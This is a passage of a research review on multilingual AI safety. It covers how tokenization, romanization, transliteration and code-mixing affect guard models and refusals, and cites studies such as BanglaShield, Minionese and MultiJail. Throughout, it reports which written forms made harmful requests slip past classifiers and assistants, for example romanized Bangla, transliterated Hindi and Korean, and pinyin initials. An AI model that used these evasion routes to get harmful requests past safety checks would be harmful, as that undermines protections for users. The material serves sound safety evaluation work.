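The same window holds about 2,500 characters of English with Llama 3's tokenizer. The table's minimums don't apply unchanged to Qwen3, whose pattern lets some vowel signs join the next letter. This can merge at most two chunks into one, so Qwen3 needs at least half the listed number of tokens, or about 37 per 100 characters of Khmer.

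Actual tokenizers may produce many more tokens than these minimums. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measured 37 tokens per 100 characters of Thai for Gemma 3, whose tokenizer doesn't split at vowel signs. That is about nine times the minimum for a pattern that includes marks in words.

If software simply cuts off a text after 512 tokens, the classifier can't detect anything harmful in the rest. Meta recommends dividing longer prompts into segments and checking them in parallel. This covers the whole text but adds opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, its errors are independent, and one flagged segment is enough to block a prompt. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, a harmless text of 1,000 words would have these chances of being blocked:

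| Language | Segments | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3% |
| Nepali | 8 | 8% |
| Odia | 33 | 28% |

A cut between two segments can also split a harmful instruction so that neither half looks harmful. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but further increases their number. These problems mainly affect small classifiers, because guard models built on large language models usually accept many thousands of tokens.

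### Guards that judge each token

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. A guard model that waits for the complete answer can only flag harmful text that the user has already seen. Some newer guards therefore classify the answer token by token.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes both kinds, built on the same Qwen3 models. One version takes a complete text and generates a label. The streaming version adds small classifiers to the model's last layer. One classifies the user's whole prompt at its final token. Another labels each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on the text up to that point. To avoid reacting to a single stray label, the guard flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens are labeled controversial or unsafe.

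Training this guard required a label for every token, but most safety datasets label only whole answers. Qwen's developers therefore had several language models continue each unsafe answer from every token. They looked for the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and where another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. They labelled this token and all later ones unsafe.

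The developers also had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flagged token fell within that sentence 86% of the time. Detection was harder when a model reasoned before answering, and the guard caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

A rule that counts tokens has different effects in different languages. Two consecutive tokens cover about one and a half English words but only a seventh of an Odia word, so a brief error inside one Odia word could stop an answer. A delay of 128 tokens lets through about 100 English words but only nine Odia words.

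Because a streaming guard judges text token by token, it might also flag the Burmese word for "chair", which begins with the slur *kalar*, before the rest of the word arrives. Qwen's training method should reduce such errors, since most continuations of a harmless sentence about furniture would be harmless.

If judging partial words were a serious problem in unsegmented scripts, the streaming guard should do much worse than the full-text version in Chinese and Japanese. The table shows how many F1 points each model size lost on answers in PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, with controversial answers counted as unsafe.

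| Language | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.4 (a gain) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Chinese | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Chinese lost the least on average, while Korean, which has spaces, lost about as much as Japanese. Unmarked word boundaries therefore don't explain the losses. The amount of safety training data doesn't explain them well either, since Korean had more than three times as much as Spanish. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

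On Chinese prompts from another benchmark, RTP-LX, the largest streaming model had an F1 of 80.0, compared with 90.6 for the full-text version, though it scored slightly higher than that version on English prompts. Both versions read complete prompts and use the same tokenizer, so the way the tokenizer divides Chinese can't explain the gap by itself.

Streaming creates another difficulty if the assistant and the guard have different tokenizers. According to Qwen's model card, developers should convert the assistant's text into Qwen3 tokens and feed them to the guard as they arrive. Qwen3 normally represents 是一个 as one token. If the assistant outputs 是 and 一个 as separate tokens and a program passes on 是 immediately, the guard receives a sequence that would have been rare in its training data.

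Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such partial tokens by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying its first part, which ended at a word boundary inside a token. Accuracy dropped by 60% to 95% compared with prompts that ended at a token boundary, and larger models were often affected more. The experiment measured next-token predictions, so the effect on a guard's labels could be much smaller. A program can avoid the problem by waiting for a few more characters before it passes text to the guard, which adds a short delay.

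The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) computes a risk score for the text so far at every token. One variant of *PGuard* (2026) classifies each position separately, while others track how risk develops from one position to the next. *ProbGuard* estimates risk from the assistant's next-token probabilities. According to its documentation, results depend on the tokenizer, and its developers tested it mainly in English.

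*SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging individual tokens leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, so it checks complete sentences while the assistant continues writing. This makes sense for English, but Thai writers normally don't end sentences with a full stop. A Thai version would need a way to find sentence boundaries, and errors in finding them would affect how long the guard waits and how much context it has.

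### From tokenization to unsafe decisions

The argument that tokenization makes guard models less safe goes like this:

1. Tokenizers divide some languages into smaller tokens, or into tokens that match words less well.
2. A model learns less about the meaning of text divided in this way.
3. A guard model with a weaker grasp of a text makes more wrong decisions about it.
4. Therefore guard models miss more harm, or raise more false alarms, in these languages.

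The measurements of tokens per word and of Chinese word boundaries support the first premise. The best evidence on what models learn is another experiment by Regmi and colleagues, who trained three small language models on Nepali and English. They scored each model's predictions of new Nepali text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Tokenizer | Amount of training | Bits per byte in Nepali |
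|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4 billion tokens | 0.4080 |
| Counts combining marks | 4 billion tokens | 0.3899 |
| Letters only | 6.36 billion tokens, the same text as the model above | 0.3925 |

The better tokenizer improved predictions by 4.4% for the same number of training tokens. But about 86% of this gain disappeared when the letters-only model was trained on the same text, which took 59% more computation. The remaining difference is too small to separate from chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. In this experiment, the poor tokenizer hurt predictions mainly by reducing how much text the model could be trained on within a fixed budget. A developer with enough computation can recover most of the loss without changing the tokenizer.

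Tokens per word is also a poor way to choose between different models. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), Gemma 2 had the fewest tokens per word of three models, 2.72, but the weakest scores. Llama 3.2 used 2.94 and predicted the text best. Because the models also differed in size, design and training data, the comparison shows that other differences can outweigh tokenization, but not that more tokens help.

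Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that a model's safety behaviour can change when the same string is split into different tokens. This direct evidence makes the argument plausible for guard models, where it otherwise rests on an analogy with keyword filters. But ordinary users' text is split in the standard way, as the model's training text was, so the finding is only weak evidence about the gap between languages.

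With Qwen3's tokenizer, 20% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, so tokens often don't match words. Yet the largest full-text Qwen3Guard scores 76.6 on Chinese answers and 78.4 on English ones, with Spanish and French in between. Chinese made up 27% of the guard's safety training data, more than any other language. A mismatch between tokens and words therefore doesn't seem to do much harm when a model has plenty of training text.

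*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether tokenization causes uneven safety. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten language models 500 prompts translated into each of 12 South Asian languages, and had GPT-4o label every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers got the same label in all the languages for only 12.8% of prompts. The paper calls this variation across languages safety drift.

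To check whether the models were unable to process some scripts, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of the prompts through the tokenizers of two multilingual models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. Neither tokenizer produced an unknown token in any of the languages. They concluded that script coverage was not the source of safety drift, and that the tokenizers differed mainly in how finely they divided the text.

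The result rules out one simple explanation, that these two tokenizers replace whole words or letters with a meaningless placeholder. It doesn't show that they represent all 12 languages equally well. It also doesn't apply to the ten models whose answers drifted, because neither IndicBERT nor XLM-R was among them.

Checking for unknown tokens would also reveal little about a byte-level tokenizer, which never produces any. GPT-2's tokenizer would pass in Nepali, even though it needs 10.97 tokens per word. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1, one of the ten models in *IndicSafe*, would pass in Odia with 16.78 tokens per word. By comparison, XLM-R averaged 1.47 tokens per word across the 12 languages.

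A tokenizer with no unknown tokens preserves the information in the text, but the model still has to learn what the tokens mean. A common English insult may be a single token that appeared thousands of times, in different contexts, in the model's training data. The same insult in Odia may be a series of 15 or more byte fragments, each of which also occurs in thousands of unrelated words. The model has to learn that this series is an insult from far fewer examples. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mention token-level uncertainty as one possible cause of ambiguous answers.

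The current tokenizers above do worst on Odia, which was also among the languages with the most ambiguous answers in *IndicSafe*. GPT-4o labelled 33% of Llama 3.1's Odia answers ambiguous, compared with 13% across all the languages. This fits the argument from tokenization, but Odia also has little training text, which would produce the same pattern.

A shortage of Odia text is a more likely main cause of Odia's poor results than the way a letters-only pattern cuts up its words. The shortage leaves the tokenizer with few Odia tokens and the model with few examples to learn from. A comparison with Marathi gives limited evidence for this. The pattern cuts Marathi words into slightly more chunks than Odia words, 4.9 on average against 4.8, but Marathi was among the languages with the most safe answers and the fewest ambiguous ones.

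## Transliteration, mixed languages and mixed scripts

Comparing two languages, such as Odia and Marathi, can't fully separate the effects of tokenization from those of training data, because the languages differ in both. Comparing several written forms of one language at least keeps the meaning of the prompts the same. These forms are also common. At an Indian maternal health service described in *Script Gap* (2025), 56% of messages are romanized.

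### One phrase in several written forms

Transliteration means writing a language in another script. Formal systems give each letter a fixed equivalent, so a reader can recover the original spelling. Informal romanization has no fixed spelling, and people write roughly what they hear. Code-mixing instead brings in words from another language, as when a Bangla speaker says "use" instead of *byabohar*. The table shows several ways to write "How do I use the phone?" in Bangla.

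| Written form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | ফোন কীভাবে ব্যবহার করব? |
| Formal transliteration | phona kībhābe byabahāra karaba? |
| Informal romanization | phone kibhabe byabohar korbo? |
| Another informal romanization | fon kivabe bebohar korbo? |
| Code-mixed, in two scripts | phone কীভাবে use করব? |
| Code-mixed, in Latin letters | phone kivabe use korbo? |

The romanized prompts of Kabir and colleagues spell the Bangla words for "how" and "use" as *kibhabe* and *byabohar*, while *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) has *kivabe* and *bebohar*. If "phone", "how" and "use" each have two common spellings, a phrase made up of these three words has eight, and an exact-match keyword filter would need to list them all. Writers of romanized Arabic also use digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, so صباح ("morning") may appear as *sabah*, *saba7* or *9aba7*.

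Informal romanization loses information too. Kabir and colleagues point out that romanized Bangla doesn't distinguish long vowels from short ones and uses *s* for several consonants. দিন ("day") and দীন ("poor") both become *din*. A program that converts romanized text back to Bangla script therefore has to guess some words from context.

Researchers use "mixed" for texts that mix languages, scripts or both, which makes their results easy to confuse. The last two rows of the table both show mixed languages, but only the second-to-last also shows mixed scripts. In ordinary mixed text, writers switch languages or scripts between words and aren't trying to disguise anything, unlike people who put look-alike letters inside a word.

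A keyword list in one script can't match text in another, but a trained model can handle both if it has learned from both.

### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

The most detailed comparison is *BanglaShield*, from October 2026. Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and labelled each as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They assigned the labels by rule from the categories in the source datasets, without reviewing individual prompts.

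A language model produced the romanized versions, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed versions, a program translated each prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the Bangla words with their translations, and substituted the translations for a random selection of the words, about 40% on average. The inserted words kept their own scripts, so these prompts mix scripts as well as languages.

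The result isn't always something a Bangla speaker would write. In one safe prompt, a customer wonders how to ask a seller for help: *Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?* The code-mixed version correctly replaces the Bangla word for "seller" with the English one, but also replaces *sohayota* ("help") with "for".

The test set has 1,351 unsafe and 698 safe prompts, each in all three forms. Six language models classified the prompts and, in a separate test, responded to the unsafe ones. The table shows how many unsafe prompts each model labelled safe, and how often it complied with harmful or severe requests when no filter was in place.

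| Model | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 24.3% | 29.6% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
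| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 34.0% |

Every model missed more unsafe prompts in romanized form, but the increase ranged from 2 percentage points for Gemma to 39 for Command A+. Without Command A+, the mean miss rate would rise from 47% to 59%. TigerLLM specializes in Bangla, yet its miss rate rose by 20 points. Code-mixing had much less effect, and Llama 4 missed slightly fewer code-mixed prompts. None of the six is among the strongest current models, which may handle romanized Bangla better.

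Changing only the written form altered a model's label for 9% to 31% of prompts. Some labels changed from wrong to right, so many of the changes cancel out in the averages.

Romanization increased compliance for four models but sharply reduced it for TigerLLM and Command A+, so the mean hardly changed. These two models probably complied less because they understood the romanized prompts less well. They also responded appropriately to fewer of Kabir and colleagues' offensive prompts, which contain no request for harmful help and so usually call for a useful answer. TigerLLM's rate fell from 76% in Bangla script to 33% in romanized form, and Command A+'s fell from 71% to 25%.

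The compliance figures are also less reliable than the miss rates. Two language models judged each response, and they agreed in only 48% of cases on whether the assistant had complied. A third model settled the disagreements.

Kabir and colleagues also tested three guard models. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and IndicGuard covers ten Indian ones.

| Guard model | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized |
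|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanization. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts. To account for both errors, we can subtract the false alarm rate from the share of unsafe prompts caught. For Llama Guard 3, this difference fell from 42 points to 28. It flagged more safe and unsafe prompts after romanization, but became worse at telling them apart.

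For prompts in Bangla script, putting PolyGuard in front of the assistants reduced average compliance from 36% to 20%, and IndicGuard reduced it to 17%. For romanized prompts, each filter reduced it from 34% to 23%. But in Bangla script they also blocked more than 60% of the offensive prompts, most of which deserved an answer.

### A classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues then built their own classifier from MuRIL, a model for Indian languages whose original training included pairs of native-script and transliterated text. They trained it further on 7,172 prompts in all three forms. The classifier has 237 million parameters, about 130 times fewer than Gemma 4 31B. It missed 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% of code-mixed ones and 0.4% of romanized ones.

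They also trained three versions, each on a single form, to see how well each handled the other forms. The scores below are F1 averaged over the four labels.

| Test prompts | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

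The version trained on romanized prompts did well on romanized prompts and badly on Bangla script, so Latin letters aren't a serious obstacle in themselves. The problem is poor transfer between the two scripts, even though the prompts have the same meaning and MuRIL was pretrained on both scripts. Transfer between Bangla script and code-mixed prompts is much better, presumably because about 60% of the words in a code-mixed prompt are in Bangla script.

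The near-zero miss rates are unlikely to hold for real users. The training and test prompts come from the same six sources, each with its own style and typical labels, so the classifier could learn to recognize the source and infer the label from it. The six language models did not have this advantage.

The safe prompts make the task even easier, because 576 of the 698 in the test set are product complaints that a program inserted into fixed templates. The classifier got all 576 right, so every false alarm must have been among the other 122. Its reported scores imply about 17 false alarms in Bangla script (14% of the 122) and 24 in romanized form (20%). On average, the six language models flagged at most 5% of the same 122 prompts in Bangla script. An operator who relied on the overall scores would badly underestimate how often the classifier blocks ordinary questions.

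The romanized prompts have a similar weakness. One model produced all of them, for both training and testing, and nobody checked them by hand. The classifier may have learned that model's spellings and could do worse when someone types *kivabe* instead of *kibhabe*.

### Smaller effects and opposite results

Hassan and Hossain also compared written forms of Bangla, but with only 16 unsafe prompts per form in most of their tests. TigerLLM gave unsafe answers to 56% of them in standard Bangla and 38% in romanized form. The 95% confidence intervals, 33–77% and 19–61%, overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The model also refused 60% of the harmless romanized prompts, compared with 13% in standard Bangla.

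The scoring adds further uncertainty because a program counted any answer to an unsafe prompt as unsafe unless it contained a refusal phrase, even if the model had misunderstood the question. The romanized text is also unnatural because the conversion rules leave out many vowels. One prompt has *sngbednshil* for "sensitive", where most people would write something like *songbedonshil*.

Hassan and Hossain trained a small classifier on all their written forms and put it in front of a smaller version of TigerLLM. The combined system gave unsafe answers to only 3 of 41 unsafe prompts in standard Bangla, and to the same number in romanized Bangla. This agrees with BanglaShield's finding that training on both forms removes most of the difference between them. Regional dialects remained a problem, though, because the system refused 61% of harmless prompts written in them.

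In *Unseen Harm*, a study of Urdu, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label posts as hate, offensive or normal, translate them into English and label the translations. The label changed for 16% to 32% of posts, depending on the model. For every model, these changes were least frequent in two datasets, one in Roman Urdu and one that mixes Roman Urdu with English.

This doesn't show that the models judged Roman Urdu more accurately, because a model that labels a hateful post "normal" in both versions counts as consistent. The datasets also contain different posts, and researchers built the mixed one to study emotions rather than hate speech. Results also varied by translation system. On a sample of 125 posts, the label changed for 12–15% with Google Translate and 19–25% with another system. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the pattern for Roman Urdu suggestive rather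 than conclusive.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of BanglaShield's result. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, the jailbreak success rate was 75.5% for prompts in native script, 41.6% for romanized prompts, and 48.8% for prompts that alternated between the two scripts line by line.

But this test counted a success when the model said it would comply, not when it gave a harmful answer. The prompts combined harmless Wikipedia text with instructions meant to pressure the model, which had to say in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. A reply in the wrong format counted as abstaining, so romanization could lower the success rate just by confusing the model. When models could answer freely, nearly every response counted as a success.

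Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop partly to tokenization, because the drop correlates with the share of romanized text (about 0.3) and with the number of bytes per character (about −0.3). But Latin letters take fewer bytes than Indic ones, so the share of romanized text and the bytes per character measure almost the same thing. The correlations show that script matters, but they are not evidence about the effect of token boundaries.

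Chinese has a standard romanization, pinyin, which children learn at school and many people use for typing. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) rewrote only the toxic term in each sentence and left the rest in ordinary characters. The table gives the average share of toxic sentences that the nine tested models detected.

| Form of the toxic term | Instructions in Chinese | Instructions in English |
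|---|---|---|
| Original characters | 86% | 81% |
| Traditional characters | 90% | 81% |
| Full pinyin | 79% | 66% |
| Pinyin initials only | 57% | 45% |

Models handled full pinyin better than most of the other changes in the study, and two of the nine detected more toxic sentences with pinyin than with the original characters when the instructions were in Chinese. Detection fell for the other seven, and for all nine when the instructions were in English. Models did much worse with initials, probably because initials leave out much of the information. The letters *sr*, for example, could stand for 生日 (*shengri*, "birthday") or for many other words.

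Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, studied code-mixing in prompts that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India had written. Each prompt had led an image generator to produce a picture that the student considered harmful. The researchers ran two safety filters on the code-mixed prompts and on versions with the non-English parts translated into English.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
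|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English, safe when code-mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when code-mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged only 5.46% of the English versions, so the small figure in the first row means that it missed 39% of those prompts when they were code-mixed. It also flagged some prompts only in their code-mixed versions, which nearly offset the misses and left its overall rate at 4.9%. Perspective API's overall rate fell from 20.9% in English to 20.6%. Code-mixing therefore made the filters less consistent but not much more lenient overall.

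Some of the changes were improvements. One filter passed an English request for a picture of a man holding a rope, but flagged the request when it used *igiya*, the Hausa word for "rope". Rastogi and colleagues don't give the correct label for each prompt, so readers can't calculate miss rates from the table.

The largest effects come from tests of whether assistants refuse harmful requests. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 such requests into other languages, then transliterated the translations. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack.

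| Language and model | Success rate, ordinary translation | Success rate, transliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 15% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya Expanse | 14% | 98% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen2.5 | 90% | 0% |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5 | 75% | 0% |

The Hindi and Korean figures suggest that romanization almost completely disabled refusals, but an attack would also count as successful if the model misread the request and answered a different question. The researchers removed garbled answers by checking their language, length and characters, but these checks can't detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

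The last two rows are even harder to interpret. Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba already use Latin letters, so converting them to Latin letters should have changed very little. A fall from 90% to 0% suggests a problem in the data or scoring rather than safer behaviour. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect of transliteration depends on a language's original script, but these unexplained results weaken that conclusion.

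Code-mixing also had a much larger effect in *Minionese* than in BanglaShield. When a request was mostly in English, with only the wording that made it harmful in Yoruba, Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 82% of the time. BanglaShield's program chose which words to switch at random, so the choice of words may matter more than the number switched.

Evidence that romanization can weaken refusals dates back to at least 2024. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues found that unsafe answers from GPT-4 rose from 2.5% in standard Arabic to 12.1% in transliterated Arabic, while misunderstandings rose from 2.3% to 28.7%.

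### Familiar spellings, English words and misunderstood requests

One likely reason for the conflicting results is that some forms are much more common in training data than others. Traditional Chinese characters have different code points from simplified ones and often different tokens, but they appear in a great deal of published text, and models detected toxic terms in them at least as well on average as in simplified characters. Pinyin has one standard spelling for each syllable, so the same spelling recurs often in training data. In informal romanized Bangla, a word can have several spellings, so each one is rarer. BanglaShield's classifiers trained on a single form are the best evidence that familiarity matters, because the researchers controlled the data used in that training. The amount of romanized text in the large language models' training data is unknown, so for those models the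 explanation remains an inference.

Higher token counts are a less likely explanation. The average romanized prompt in BanglaShield has 161 characters and about as many bytes, compared with 149 characters and around 400 bytes in Bangla script. Latin text also has no vowel signs where a letters-only pattern could split words. If long token sequences were the main problem, romanization should have helped. The tokens in romanized text may still match Bangla words badly, since tokenizers learn most of their Latin-letter tokens from English and other European languages.

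Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu benefits from sharing words and tokens with English. Some of this overlap is real, as when people use English words such as "meeting". But shared letters alone can mislead a model, since in romanized Hindi *main* means "I" and *the* means "were". BanglaShield provides some evidence against this benefit, because inserting English words reduced the language models' average F1 by 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 for Hindi words and 1.8 for Urdu words. Some of the English insertions were wrong, such as "for" in place of "help", so natural code-mixing might still show an advantage.

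Misunderstanding probably explains more of the disagreement, because different tests count it in opposite ways.

| System that misunderstands a harmful prompt | Likely response | What the test records |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or guard model | labels the prompt safe | a miss |
| Assistant, scored on harmful help | answers a different question | no harmful compliance |
| Assistant, scored on refusals | answers a different question | a successful attack |

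This would explain why romanization made Command A+ look much worse as a classifier but much safer as an assistant. In *IndicJR*, where the task was harmless, a model that misread the prompt might abstain or use the wrong format, and the test would count either as a failed attack.

Models can also understand a romanized request and still handle it badly. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 53% of harmful requests in romanized Bangla, compared with 44% in Bangla script, so it must have understood many of the romanized ones. *Script Gap* tested how well models sorted patients' messages by urgency. In their reasoning, the models correctly identified the symptoms in romanized messages, but their decisions were less reliable, with an average penalty of 8.6%. Safety training in one written form may therefore carry over to another less well than general comprehension does.

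Ifebi and colleagues looked for such a gap inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations. The probe worked well in most languages, even where the model often failed to refuse. They conclude that the model represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. They think romanization causes an earlier failure, in which the model no longer represents the request as harmful. But they present probe results only for ordinary translations, so this part of the explanation is untested.

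A system can also flag toxic texts correctly while misinterpreting the terms in them. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on ten examples, it detected 99% of toxic sentences with pinyin initials, up from 51%. But it also flagged 31% of harmless texts, up from 3%, and human reviewers found that it still misinterpreted 63% of the abbreviated terms they checked.

Researchers could separate comprehension from safety by asking each model to translate the romanized prompts into English, then comparing refusal rates between romanized and native script only for the prompts it translated correctly. If the model still refused fewer of the romanized versions, misunderstanding could not fully explain the difference.

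## How much of the multilingual safety gap text units explain

Most research on multilingual safety compares different languages rather than written forms of one language, so text units, training data, translation quality and cultural context usually all vary at once.

### Translated requests in 2023

In 2023, translating a harmful request could get it past a leading model's safeguards. Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful English requests and their translations into nine other languages, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Shan and Yang cite its attack success rates as 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4. Those rates come from a test that added a malicious instruction to each request, so translation alone would have succeeded less often.

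In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated requests into Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. These are low-resource languages, meaning developers have little text in them to train on. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 79% of the requests when asked in at least one of the four languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

A lack of word boundaries can't explain these results. All four languages use Latin letters and put spaces between words or, in Hmong, between syllables. MultiJail's low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, also put spaces between words. Tokenizers may still split their words into many pieces, as they do in Yoruba, but a shortage of training text is the simpler explanation.

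### A statistical model of safety failures

An attack success rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in every language, the prompt may be hard to refuse, or something may go wrong only in the language tested. Researchers at Stanford University tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They ran MultiJail's prompts in all ten languages on 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, varying the settings that control randomness to get 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, giving 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each was safe.

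The researchers adapted item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here a language model is the student and refusing a harmful prompt is the correct answer. The probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

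| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | how safe the configuration is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much safer or less safe it is in this language |
| $\beta_i$ | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | extra difficulty that all prompts share in this language |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | any further difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| $\alpha_i$ | how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

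Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the configuration's ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2. The chance of a safe response is then 88%. If translating the prompt adds a $\tau$ of 1, the chance falls to 73%, or to 50% if $\tau$ is 2.

Different combinations of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ could fit the same data. If every Thai prompt is harder by one unit, $\gamma$ could be 1, or $\tau$ could be 1 for each prompt. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. For the other prompts, the estimation method also pulled $\tau$ towards zero unless the data clearly supported a different value.

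### Less safe in English

Attack success rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across the 61 configurations. In 22 of them, English was the least safe language, worse even than the low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models generally followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

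The 22 configurations aren't independent, because settings of the same model behave very similarly. With one configuration per model, English was the worst language for six of 16 models. The researchers also tested 53 configurations on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, and English was again worst for 22. These included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the first 22, so the direction of the gap can depend on the prompts as well as the model.

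Only 2.2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages showed obvious incomprehension, and excluding those responses changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point, so Grok wasn't simply failing to understand these languages. However, this check would miss cases where a model half understood a prompt and refused it out of caution.

Overall, the language of a prompt did little to predict whether the response would be safe. The researchers tested several predictors on responses they had held back, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

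| Information the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| language | 0.53 |
| model configuration | 0.70 |
| model configuration and language | 0.71 |
| how often other responses to the same prompt in the same language were safe | 0.89 |
| the full statistical model | 0.94 |

Adding the language to the model configuration raised the score by only 0.01. For these assistants, the model and prompt matter much more than the language. That may not hold for the open-weight models and small filters that the study left out.

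Responses in low-resource languages were also less consistent across the ten attempts, which an average can hide. If a model gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time to every prompt, a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one. If it always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, asking again doesn't change the result.

### Translation, culture and token length

After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Thai and Chinese. Javanese and Swahili prompts have spaces between words, while Thai and Chinese ones don't. Chinese and Thai also had among the smallest prompt-specific effects, $\tau$. The average size of $\tau$, ignoring its sign, was 0.54 in Chinese and 0.59 in Thai, compared with 0.89 in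 Javanese and 0.78 in Korean.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Because $\tau$ covers only the differences specific to a prompt and language, this 1% is not the share of the safety gap caused by mistranslation. Despite this low figure, native speakers who rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11%. Most of these problems made little difference to safety, but a few made a very large one.

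The most extreme case is a request about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali version asks about warming up a car, and the judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe. Different versions of this prompt account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. The researchers also report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, and that theft ranks highest, with an average $\tau$ of 4.0 among the 100 largest gaps. Without those seven cases, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, lower than for most other categories. The evidence that theft is unusually hard to recognize across languages therefore comes largely from one prompt.

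Cultural differences seem to explain some of the gaps that remain when the translation is good. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for someone's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. The sample is small and was chosen for its extreme gaps, so it can't show how common such mismatches are.

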